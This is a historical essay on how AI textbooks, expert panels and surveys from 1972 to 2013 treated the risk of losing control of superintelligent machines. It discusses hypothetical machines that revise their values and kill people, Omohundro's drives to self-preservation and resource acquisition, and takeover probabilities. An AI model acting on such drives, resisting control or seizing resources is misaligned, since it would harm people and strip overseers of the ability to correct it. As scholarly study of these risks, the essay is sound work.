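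Russell and Norvig described how a machine could go wrong whether its values stayed fixed or changed. If people in 1800 had built a very powerful machine and given it the morals of the day, it would now be fighting to restore slavery and take the vote away from women. But a machine allowed to revise its own values could notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects because insects have primitive brains, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason. Russell and Norvig did not claim to know how to avoid both outcomes.

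They also cited Omohundro's argument that even a chess program could be dangerous, and the Riemann hypothesis example attributed to Minsky. They concluded that anyone who lets a program learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if the program is only meant to play chess. This plain statement of the control concern appeared in the field's standard textbook about four years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

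The sceptical arguments became stronger too. Besides the S-shaped curve, Russell and Norvig now suggested that designing an ultraintelligent machine might be a problem so hard that exponential progress in hardware would not help. Each small increase in the size of such a problem multiplies the computation required, and if there are no shortcuts, physical limits such as the speed of light will eventually stop progress. They added that nobody knew where those limits were. Like McDermott's argument about diminishing gains, this is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but it does not settle whether people could control an ultraintelligent machine.

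Both editions end similarly. Russell and Norvig acknowledged that AI at or beyond the human level could threaten people's autonomy, freedom and even survival. They then compared AI with printing, plumbing, air travel and the telephone, whose benefits have outweighed their harms. The 2010 edition describes a machine that kills everyone, then makes this comparison within a few dozen pages. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because none of those technologies pursues goals.

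The three-and-a-half-page discussion takes up only about 0.3% of the third edition, which the publisher lists at 1,152 pages. It comes at the back of the book, but the opening chapter also mentions the singularity on page 12 and Friendly AI on page 27.

Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, was still changing his mind. By then he had come to think its old question was possibly the most important one facing humanity, and in 2013 he made it the subtitle of *The Future of AI*, a set of slides for a panel at the main international AI conference. In *Human Compatible*, he recalled that the people who had begun by 2010 to consider that superhuman AI might be bad were "mostly outsiders". The people named in the third edition fit that description fairly well, with the obvious exception of Minsky. Yudkowsky and Vinge worked outside the field, and Omohundro had left his university post.

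### The other textbooks

Before 1995, many students learned AI from textbooks by Patrick Winston, who succeeded Minsky as director of MIT's AI laboratory, or by Elaine Rich, who later revised hers with Kevin Knight. Winston's *Artificial Intelligence* went through three editions between 1977 and 1992, and Rich and Knight's edition appeared in 1991. Both books are about techniques, such as searching through possible moves or representing knowledge. Neither has a section on what machines more capable than people might do. Nor does Nils Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998), whose last chapter is about how to put an agent's parts together.

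George Luger of the University of New Mexico began his textbook, which reached a sixth edition in 2009, with Eden, Prometheus and *Frankenstein* to explain why AI arouses so much controversy. In his view, Western culture has long held that the desire for knowledge ends in disaster, and modern technology has made the disaster seem closer. He did not examine whether machines could escape control. Luger did not call the fear groundless, though some readers may find it dismissive to trace a fear to mythology without answering it.

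David Poole and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia included a short section on social and ethical consequences in the last chapter of their 2010 textbook. In the 2017 second edition, that chapter, *Retrospect and Prospect*, attributes the fear that autonomous robots may rebel like Frankenstein's monster to "our collective subconscious", then discusses insurance, legislation and professional codes for engineers. The 2017 wording is too late to be evidence of attitudes before 2014, but it shows that textbook authors could still treat the fear as a subject for films and novels three years after Bostrom's book.

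### Nilsson's history

Nilsson also wrote a history of the field, which helps in interpreting omissions from textbooks. When he published *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson 2010), he had worked in AI for fifty years and had served as president of AAAI. In the book, he expected people to achieve human-level AI, probably in this century, and devoted about four pages to the possible consequences.

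He quoted Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine in full, including the condition about docility that other writers usually leave out. He followed it with a 1987 passage by the mathematician Jack Schwartz, whom he called a "sometime critic of AI". Schwartz wrote that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, there was little reason to think the first successes could not lead quickly to superintelligence. Schwartz doubted the field's prospects but did not deny what success might bring.

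Nilsson was cooler about Vinge, Kurzweil and the singularity. He called some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish", reported that the idea of a singularity had "provoked much derision", and left readers to judge for themselves. His report is good evidence from an insider that people ridiculed the singularity, but he did not say who they were or whether they also ridiculed the idea that it was dangerous. They could have been ridiculing other things, such as Kurzweil's timetable. Nilsson also introduced the Singularity Institute and quoted its aim of confronting "both the opportunity and the risk", but did not explain the risk.

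Nilsson turned to the risk a few pages later, wondering whether society would be ready to prevent superintelligent machines from "fighting us and each other". He again quoted Schwartz, who described humanist thinkers' fears that dictators or small oligarchies might rule through robot armies, and that people with no reason left to work might sink into pure hedonism. Nilsson then presented Omohundro's work as a response to these fears, although Omohundro was worried about machines with their own drives to preserve themselves and gather resources, not about dictators who control their robots.

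Nilsson wrote that Omohundro "brings up valid concerns" but doubted his remedy, which was to build human values into machines from the start. He objected that people would first have to agree on those values, and that their disagreements about values often lead to wars. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to run the world well. It matters less for the minimum Omohundro was asking for, since people who disagree about nearly everything else would still object to a machine that took their food supply to get better at chess.

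The passage is easy to miss. *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, a note on an internet forum where many people shared Yudkowsky's worries, treated the book as one piece of evidence on whether academics took any interest in unfriendly AI. The poster found the pages on the singularity but thought there was no mention of friendliness, "even under other names". The book does include Omohundro's warning, but describes it in terms of wisdom.

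Nilsson left the subject out of a textbook in 1998 and called the concerns valid about eleven years later. He may have changed his mind, and Omohundro had not yet made his argument in 1998. But Nilsson had already urged the field to put more effort into generally intelligent systems in a 1995 article, "Eye on the Prize", so he did not leave the subject out because he thought such machines were impossible.

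The table sets the books side by side.

| Book | Does the control concern appear? | Length | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston (1977 to 1992) | No | None | None |
| Rich and Knight (1991) | No | None | None |
| Russell and Norvig, first edition (1995) | Yes, as part of what success might bring | Short closing section | Mildly reassuring |
| Nilsson's textbook (1998) | No | None | None |
| Russell and Norvig, second edition (2003) | Yes | About two pages | Probably no threat from properly designed robots |
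| Luger, sixth edition (2009) | Only as an old cultural fear | A few paragraphs | None on control |
| Russell and Norvig, third edition (2009/10) | Yes | About three and a half pages | Self-altering programs need safeguards |
| Nilsson's history (2009/10) | Yes | Two pages on the singularity, a paragraph on Omohundro | "Valid concerns" |
| Poole and Mackworth, first edition (2010) | Ethics of AI in general | Short section | None on control |

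### What a closing chapter can show

None of these authors openly dismissed the control concern, but that is weaker evidence of their views than it seems, because textbook authors rarely spend pages ridiculing an idea. An author who thought the concern foolish would most likely leave it out, as would one who had never considered it or thought it too speculative for beginners.

Winston had no chapter on AI's effects on society, so his silence about control shows little about how important he thought it was. If he had written twenty pages on unemployment, privacy and war and left out control, one could reasonably infer that he thought it mattered less than those.

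The field's aims also help explain the textbooks' silence. By the 1990s most researchers were building systems for particular tasks, and a textbook that prepared students to build a scheduling program had no obvious place for superintelligence. Nilsson recalled sponsors who wanted to know exactly what his general-purpose robot was going to do. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that "human cognition is not in short supply" and rejected human-level AI as a goal.

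By a later count, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries had adopted Russell and Norvig's textbook, but that is little reason to give it extra weight. The teachers who chose it needed chapters on search, logic, probability and learning. Their choice shows little more than that they evidently did not find its three and a half pages on extinction disreputable enough to put them off. Those pages are in chapter 26, and few one-semester courses can have got that far in such a long book.

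The three editions record the views of only two people, but they are unusually good evidence of those views because the same authors addressed the same question three times in fifteen years and had to decide each time what to keep. Between 2003 and 2010, they removed a sentence that made robots sound about as threatening as ghosts and added an example of a machine that kills everyone to end their suffering.

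## What panels of AI researchers concluded between 2000 and 2013

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of 25 researchers to consider the long-term future of AI, including the possibility that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's two chairs summarised the results in an interim report in August 2009. That report is the closest the field came to an official view before 2014.

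The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, but it also thought researchers should do more to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Quoting only one of these views can make the panel seem either scornful or worried.

### Why AAAI set up the panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said he had felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because the "technorati" and people very concerned about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. He thought these technologists were replacing religion, and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take them up to heaven. The panel therefore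 began as a reply to people outside the field, and nothing suggests that its members' own research had alarmed them.

AAAI asked the panel to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that match or surpass human intelligence. The panel was also to review and respond to concerns about losing control of such machines, and to consider whether research guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems would be worthwhile. AAAI traced the concerns to Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, as well as to films and Asimov's laws. It also asked for "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, allowing that some might be justified.

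Several of the members appear elsewhere in this report. Oren Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on software agents that do damage while obeying orders, and Milind Tambe had co-written the 2001 reply to it. Alan Mackworth was about to publish a textbook. Andrew Ng later became one of the best-known sceptics. David McAllester is on Scott Alexander's list of researchers who took the risk seriously. Nearly all the others were also eminent computer scientists, the obvious exception being Margaret Boden, the philosopher and historian of AI.

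They worked in three groups, chaired by McAllester (control), Tambe (disruptive advances and their timing) and David Waltz of Columbia University (ethics and law). After several months of email and telephone calls, they met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009, though The New York Times gives the date as 25 February. AAAI's photograph of the attendees names 19 of the 25, and Etzioni and Mackworth are among the six missing.

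Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said that they chose to meet at Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which let them move genetic material between organisms. But they said the two situations were very different. The biologists had urgent new developments to deal with and had recently halted some experiments. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

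### What the panel found

McAllester's group complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of using AI. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and looked at attempts to write rules for autonomous systems. Those attempts presumably included the work by Etzioni and Tambe, since the chairs compare some of this research to Asimov's laws.

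Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They also report broad agreement that researchers should find better ways to work out and check what complex systems might do, to reduce surprises. Some panel members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, expecting this technical work to show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried.

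The group then suggested telling people and organisations outside AI that the radical outcomes were unlikely. It wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", explain how AI could improve people's lives, and turn attention back to problems people could act on sooner.

The interim report says that experts were comfortable and recommends that they explain why, but it does not give their rationale. The closest it comes is a remark that progress had been gradual and somewhat disappointing, which concerns when very capable machines might arrive and gives no reason to think they would be safe. McDermott and others had published better reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, and panel members may have discussed them, but the chairs did not say so.

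The panel's advice to the public is also in some tension with its research proposals. If researchers still needed to define an intelligence explosion before they could estimate its likelihood, it was somewhat premature to assure the public that the likelihood was low. The panel could reasonably answer that people often judge a vague idea improbable before anyone has made it precise, and that making it precise is a good way to check that judgment. But this reasoning supports a more tentative announcement than the one the panel proposed.

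Verification research was relevant to the futurists' worries. Wiener's bottle factory produces an unexpected outcome because nobody has worked out what its instructions will lead to, and methods for establishing the range of a system's behaviour would help people do that. Tambe's group also recommended research on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. Such explanations would help an operator know when to press the off switch. The panel did not present any of this as preparation for superintelligence, though, and people had ordinary reasons to want it, such as making medical software reliable.

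The panel rejected the large-scale version of the control concern but wanted work to begin on a smaller version. This differs from postponement in McCarthy's sense because the panel saw useful work to do at once.

Tambe's group also discussed privacy and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI. It imagined malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period before harming them. The chairs knew of no such case, but the panel wanted research on defences before one occurred. The interim report calls this group's subject "shorter-term challenges" and gives no dates for major advances, although AAAI had asked about timing. Waltz's group considered who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, and how people would respond to machines that seemed to have feelings.

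### The panel as evidence

Horvitz and Selman described the members as "thoughtful computer scientists" and leading researchers, but did not explain how they chose them. The panel was not a sample of the profession, and it included none of the best-known people on the other side, such as Vinge, Omohundro or Yudkowsky. It also did not include Russell, who was then revising his textbook. Anyone inclined to defend Good's argument would have had to rely on the published version.

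It is hard to tell which arguments the panel members read. The interim report has no references, and the only writers it names are Kurzweil and Asimov. AAAI's charge to the panel also names Good and Vinge. Neither document mentions Omohundro's 2008 paper, which gave a reason to expect trouble from machines with almost any goal. The panel may have considered that argument, but the panel's scepticism is not evidence that it had an answer.

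AAAI may have sincerely believed that its field was safe, but it also had an interest in reassuring the public. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. The members might have given the same advice about outreach even if they had been less sure of the field's safety than that advice implies.

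The interim report records no vote or minority opinion. Its chairs write of "overall" scepticism, which could describe a panel split 24 to 1 or 15 to 10. At least one member, McAllester, who chaired the group on control, seems to have disagreed about the singularity. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in a blog post, *The Singularity*, on 31 July 2009. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said that computers could outthink people within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually.

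McAllester expected two milestones. People would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later would come an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the better version does the same. He thought machines would need the chain reaction before they could do everything people can. This is Good's intelligence explosion under another name, and a reader of the interim report would not learn that the man in charge of the subject believed in it. (Fortnow himself disagreed with McAllester, because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.)

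The two accounts are partly compatible. "Coming" may mean "soon", and a chairman may report a majority view he doesn't share. Fortnow also does not record McAllester as calling the chain reaction dangerous, so the post shows disagreement about whether an explosion would happen, but not about whether people would lose control.

Other members who spoke about the panel were closer to its official position. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar very optimistic about AI and believing that the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, were far off. The meeting left him more worried about privacy and more inclined to speak out, particularly about how much data organisations collected on people's lives, but he gave no sign of having become more worried about superintelligence.

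About five years later, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the general view had been that AI needed careful study but not urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and panellists had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". His recollection makes the panel sound less dismissive than the interim report does, because "not urgent" is weaker than "unlikely". He was looking back after opinion had begun to shift, so the 2009 report is the better guide to what the panel was willing to say at the time.

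The panel seems never to have issued a final report, which leaves only a summary by its two chairs of what 25 people thought. In August 2009 the chairs wrote that the panel had "not yet" issued one. Three years later a book on the singularity reprinted their text, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and AAAI's page on the study links to nothing later from the panel. The chairs had hoped to produce something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report of 1975.

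In her 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz traces the Stanford project of that name to the AAAI panel, of which she had been a member. Russell later criticized the Stanford project's 2016 report as denial.

### The newspaper version

The public heard about the panel from the press before the interim report came out. Six members had presented highlights to other researchers in a one-hour session on 15 July 2009, announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. Tambe and Waltz spoke, but McAllester was not listed as a speaker. The New York Times published its article on 25 July, and New Scientist followed on 27 July with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?"

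The New York Times reported that scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. But the panel's interim report proposes no limits on research and describes scientists as comfortable. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the Times article read a bit like a bad science-fiction story.

But the body of the article is much closer to the report than its headline and opening are. Several paragraphs in, it says that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligence and agreed they were a long way from HAL, the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001*. The alarm in the article was mostly about criminals, autonomous weapons and jobs.

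The interim report omits or barely mentions some of those worries. The newspaper said the researchers saw a legitimate concern about machines destroying a widening range of jobs, but the report does not mention unemployment. The newspaper also said they agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or would soon, but the report mentions weapons only as one example of a high-stakes decision. According to the article, the panel was looking for ways to guide research away from catastrophe, such as doing some of it in a high-security laboratory. The report omits that idea too.

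The reporter may have played up the frightening parts, or the chairs may have played them down after seeing the article. There is too little evidence to tell which. But in both accounts, most of the panel was sceptical about superintelligence.

### Stanford, April 2000

Nine years earlier, Joy and Kurzweil, whose predictions Mitchell had thought far off, had appeared together at a public symposium at Stanford University. Douglas Hofstadter held the symposium, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", on 1 April 2000. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had each recently published a book arguing that machines would overtake people within the century. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, said these books were "not the works of crackpots", presumably because Hofstadter expected some people to think they were.

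Stanford's computer science department was one of the sponsors, but the speakers came from several fields. Moravec spoke, as did John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection), and John Koza, who extended the method to evolve programs. The others included a nanotechnologist, a magazine editor and an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial life. According to an attendee's account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, 700 to 800 people came.

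Joy, who had just published an article in *Wired* on the dangers of new technology, gave the warning. He feared that self-replicating machines would give individuals the power to kill on a huge scale. Much of his concern was about what people would do with nanotechnology and engineered diseases. The Integrity Papers adds that he worried about the "mindlessness" of computers, which might process vast amounts of information with no values to guide them. That is closer to the control concern, though the wording is the attendee's.

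In organism.earth's transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a speaker who is evidently Moravec argued that societies develop something like an immune system, so if a few people made a deadly disease, a thousand times as many would work to defeat it. He put the chance of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero", because people could develop them on a small scale and any company that held back would lose to its competitors.

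The immune-system argument works best against a small group of human attackers, because the defenders outnumber them and are just as clever. It works less well against machines cleverer than all the defenders, which was the possibility in the symposium's title.

In his talk, Moravec expected household robots to advance over thirty or forty years from roughly the intelligence of a lizard to being able to reason about the world. From the second generation on, they would learn from internal signals for good and bad conditions, and an owner could add to these signals by telling the robot not to do something again. Turing had proposed much the same arrangement in 1951. Moravec gave no sign in the talk that the danger in McCarthy's reward-button example troubled him.

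Holland and Koza doubted the schedule. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* reports that Holland said software had not kept pace with hardware, and that thirty-year predictions had always failed unless they had a strong theory behind them. He believed intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. Koza thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing power than anyone had. Neither is on record as saying whether such machines would be dangerous.

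No speaker denied that intelligent machines were possible, but Hofstadter admitted that he had arranged this by inviting no serious naysayers. The symposium therefore can't show how many AI researchers shared the speakers' assumptions.

Hofstadter's impression of other scientists is known only second-hand, from a blog post titled *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*. It describes a talk he gave at a later Singularity Summit, probably the one at Stanford in 2006. He doubted Kurzweil's timescales and hopes of immortality, but was concerned that mainstream science neither took the core ideas seriously nor found serious arguments against them. If the post is accurate, he was describing scientists who dismissed the subject without refuting it, which is closer to silence than to rejection on the merits. But "mainstream science" is a wider group than AI researchers, so the post is weak evidence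 of their views in particular.

The mood at Stanford was sometimes mocking. According to The Integrity Papers, Kurzweil made up a press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware, and everyone laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing absolutely everything at full speed was probably naive.

### Beijing, August 2013

On 9 August 2013 Russell, himself an AI researcher, chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI, the field's main international conference, with funding from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In his opening slides, he argued that AI researchers want to build intelligent systems and think that more intelligence is better. He added that they believe they can succeed, that progress is accelerating, and that an industrial and military race is under way. He warned that success would be the biggest event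 in human history, "and perhaps the last event in ...".

He also put Good's sentence about the last invention on the screen, leaving out its condition that the machine be docile. He then asked the panel what the best and worst plausible outcomes were, whether researchers could affect them, whether the solutions were technical or social, and what to do now.

Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, gave the most worried answer. In his slides, he called human-level and more capable AI "very, very risky, potentially terminal", though he thought the benefits could be just as big. He cited what he called the Omohundro-Yudkowsky hypothesis, that a machine's default motives would be unfriendly to people. He considered the problem of motivation hard and understudied, but expected safety research to have plenty of easy early successes. His suggestions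 included working out how to put human values into code and building in human detectors by default.

*IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) gives the best account of the discussion. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, had written about robot ethics since 1996. She mainly recommended that people not make AI with a personality sensitive to social status, as all evolved social animals must be. A machine without this sensitivity should neither suffer from being subordinate nor want to be in charge.

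Bryson's proposal answers Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines with slaves, because a machine that doesn't care about its rank has no reason to resent its master. But it doesn't address the hypothesis on Sandberg's slides that a machine may take control to help it achieve some other goal, even if it doesn't care about status. Bryson does not say whether she and Sandberg argued about this.

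The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist, whom Bryson declined to name, said that disasters destroy only a group of people, not everyone. Bryson replied that the groups were getting bigger. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was "extremely optimistic", and she thought his recommendation was perhaps not to be afraid. As she remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard and do as well as the scientists who had worked on biological weapons, and better than the physicists. Bryson does not report what Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester, a recent president of AAAI, thought about the danger.

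The panel took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talk. Several panellists had wondered whether anyone would come, but the hall was full. Bryson concluded that people at the conference really cared about the topic. That may be true, but they may also have come to hear famous colleagues disagree.

In 2009, AAAI's panel had treated loss of control as an outsiders' fear that researchers might help to calm. In 2013, Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, raised the possibility of extinction at the field's main conference, in a session that an AI journal paid for. This was a clear change in tone, but it is much harder to show that the average researcher's opinion had changed. Thrun, who had served on the AAAI panel, was still optimistic, and the person who joined Russell in stressing the danger came from Bostrom's institute.

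In slides from about 2014, Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to machines starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work, and admitted that researchers had not predicted the success of neural networks, which many had given up on. He did not cite any new argument about danger. If he was right, much of the researchers' comfort in 2009 had depended on believing that capable machines were a long way off.

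## What expert surveys measured between 1972 and 2013

Selman's "good fraction" of AI researchers was an impression of his colleagues, not a count. Pollsters surveyed researchers about very capable machines several times before 2014, but mostly asked when the machines would arrive. An answer such as "not for a century" doesn't show whether the researcher thought the machines would be dangerous.

The table covers the main polls from before 2012. Michie reported the earliest in *Nature*. Müller and Bostrom (2016) summarised the next three in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* before describing their own larger survey. The last appears in *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the name a minority of researchers give to their goal of building general AI directly.

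| Poll | Respondents | Response rate | Question about dates | Answer | Answer about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 British and American computer scientists | Not given | Years until computers show intelligence at adult human level | Median of 50 years | About half "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" |
| 2006, AI@50 | Up to 123 people at a Dartmouth conference | Not given | Earliest that machines will simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never | None in the published results |
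| 2009, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | 21 people at the AGI-09 conference | Unknown | Year with a 50% chance of an AI that passes the Turing test, passes a third-grade school exam, or does Nobel-level research | 2040, 2030 and 2045 | None in Müller and Bostrom's summary |
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference | 41% | Year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe halts progress | Median of 2050 | None in Müller and Bostrom's summary |
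| 2011, Barrat and Goertzel | 60 people at the AGI-11 conference | Not given | When AGI will arrive | Nearly half before 2030, almost 90% before 2100 | About 85% expected it to benefit humanity |

### The 1972 poll

The oldest poll bears most directly on the control concern. Michie reported that about half of the respondents called the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". These answers would be surprising if nearly everyone in the field had dismissed the idea.

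Michie did not say how many people answered this question, and his phrase "of those replying" suggests that some of the 67 skipped it. If 60 answered, about 30 of them saw more than a negligible risk, which is 45% of everyone polled. If only 20 answered, the figure falls to 15%, and the views of the other 47 are unknown.

Michie described the 67 people polled only as working in or close to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He was probably involved, since he asked the participants at Serbelloni much the same questions that June. If he also chose whom to poll, those 67 may have been more interested in the subject than the profession as a whole was.

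They were not expecting the machines soon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 answers to the question about dates. The median was fifty years, compared with thirty to forty in almost all later surveys. (Müller and Bostrom print the answers as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, so they are probably numbers of people.)

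On that reading, about 71% expected to wait fifty years or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have thought both that the machines were fifty or more years away and that the risk of a takeover was more than negligible. Wiener held a similar combination of views in 1964. Most of the 67 also thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy, so the sample doesn't look pessimistic.

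Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next three decades, a period that includes the rise and collapse of expert systems and the years when most researchers turned to specific tasks. No known poll therefore shows what the field thought of the control concern in 1985 or 1995.

### Polls at conferences

AI@50 was a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the 1956 workshop there. The organisers asked participants to vote by wireless device on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. Of the 123 who voted on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". At first sight, this result suggests that the profession rejected the premise of the control concern.

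The wording set a very high bar, however. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Participants were much less sceptical about a narrower question. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, only 15 of 110 chose "never".

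It is also unclear how many of the voters were experts. The attendees included all the living participants of the 1956 workshop, many prominent researchers, and a group of DARPA-funded graduate students. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's view that many of the respondents were probably college students, and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Müller and Bostrom published the results of three questions, all about timing.

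The three polls from 2009 to 2011 mostly reached people with a special interest in general AI. They are poor evidence about mainstream researchers, and the samples are tiny. There was also considerable overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those whom Sandberg and Bostrom polled two years later, although the later group was slightly more cautious about dates. (Bruce Klein, who worked for an AI company and the Singularity Institute, had run a still more informal poll in 2007 about when AI would surpass people.)

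In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed researchers questions about risks as well as dates, and published the replies one by one. AI Impacts lists his interviews among its surveys of AI timelines, but they are closer to a collection of opinions. Kruel chose whom to write to, and probably only some of them wanted to discuss the subject, so a percentage calculated from the replies would describe only the people who sent them. The replies are more useful for learning the reasons researchers gave.

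### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and the middle of 2013. To avoid terms such as "singularity" that would associate it with a particular camp, they coined "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

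They asked when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that, and within thirty. They then asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

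Müller and Bostrom approached four groups:

- **PT-AI**: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were critical of large claims about progress.
- **AGI**: people at two conferences on general AI and its risks, held in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
- **EETN**: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
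- **TOP100**: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older and more senior than the average academic.

The figures for dates and for superintelligence in the next table are medians, while those for the five outcomes are means.

| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that | Very good outcome | Fairly good | Neutral | Fairly bad | Existential catastrophe |
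|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

(The survey's website, PT-AI, gives slightly higher overall figures for the five outcomes. They add up to 110%, so the published paper is the safer source.)

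Müller and Bostrom summarized the results as experts seeing about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure pools the groups and mostly reflects the two furthest from the mainstream. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and, by a rough calculation, well over half of the pooled probability of existential catastrophe. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar point about the survey's date forecasts. He noted that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that the AGI group had been the keenest to reply and had typically predicted the earliest dates.

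The best figures for mainstream opinion are therefore the 6% chance of existential catastrophe given by the Greek researchers and the 8% given by the most-cited authors. Both groups thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one. Still, 8% is a high probability for an existential catastrophe, and giving that estimate is not dismissing the danger.

But the 8% figure is a mean, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 most-cited authors dismissed the danger. The mean would be 8% if every one of them had answered 8%, and none had dismissed it. It would also be 8% if 26 had answered zero and the other three had answered 77%, in which case nearly all of the group would have dismissed it.

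The probability of catastrophe is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of it ever existing, and an 8% chance of catastrophe if it did, would put the overall chance at 4%. The condition usefully separated the question of danger from whether and when such machines would arrive, but it was awkward for respondents who did not expect them to exist. Of the 170 respondents, 28 said the probability of their existing would never reach 90%, and seven said it would never reach 50%.

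The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2011, about 85% of the people polled at AGI-11 expected AGI to benefit humanity. A year later, people at the next conference in the series gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%. These answers are compatible, because someone who sees a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 30% chance of disaster can honestly say they expect a benefit.

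### What the respondents wrote

Müller and Bostrom invited comments, and PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects them. The collection doesn't show which group each person belonged to, and people with strong views may have been more likely to comment. But the comments are first-hand statements from 2012 and 2013, some by leading researchers.

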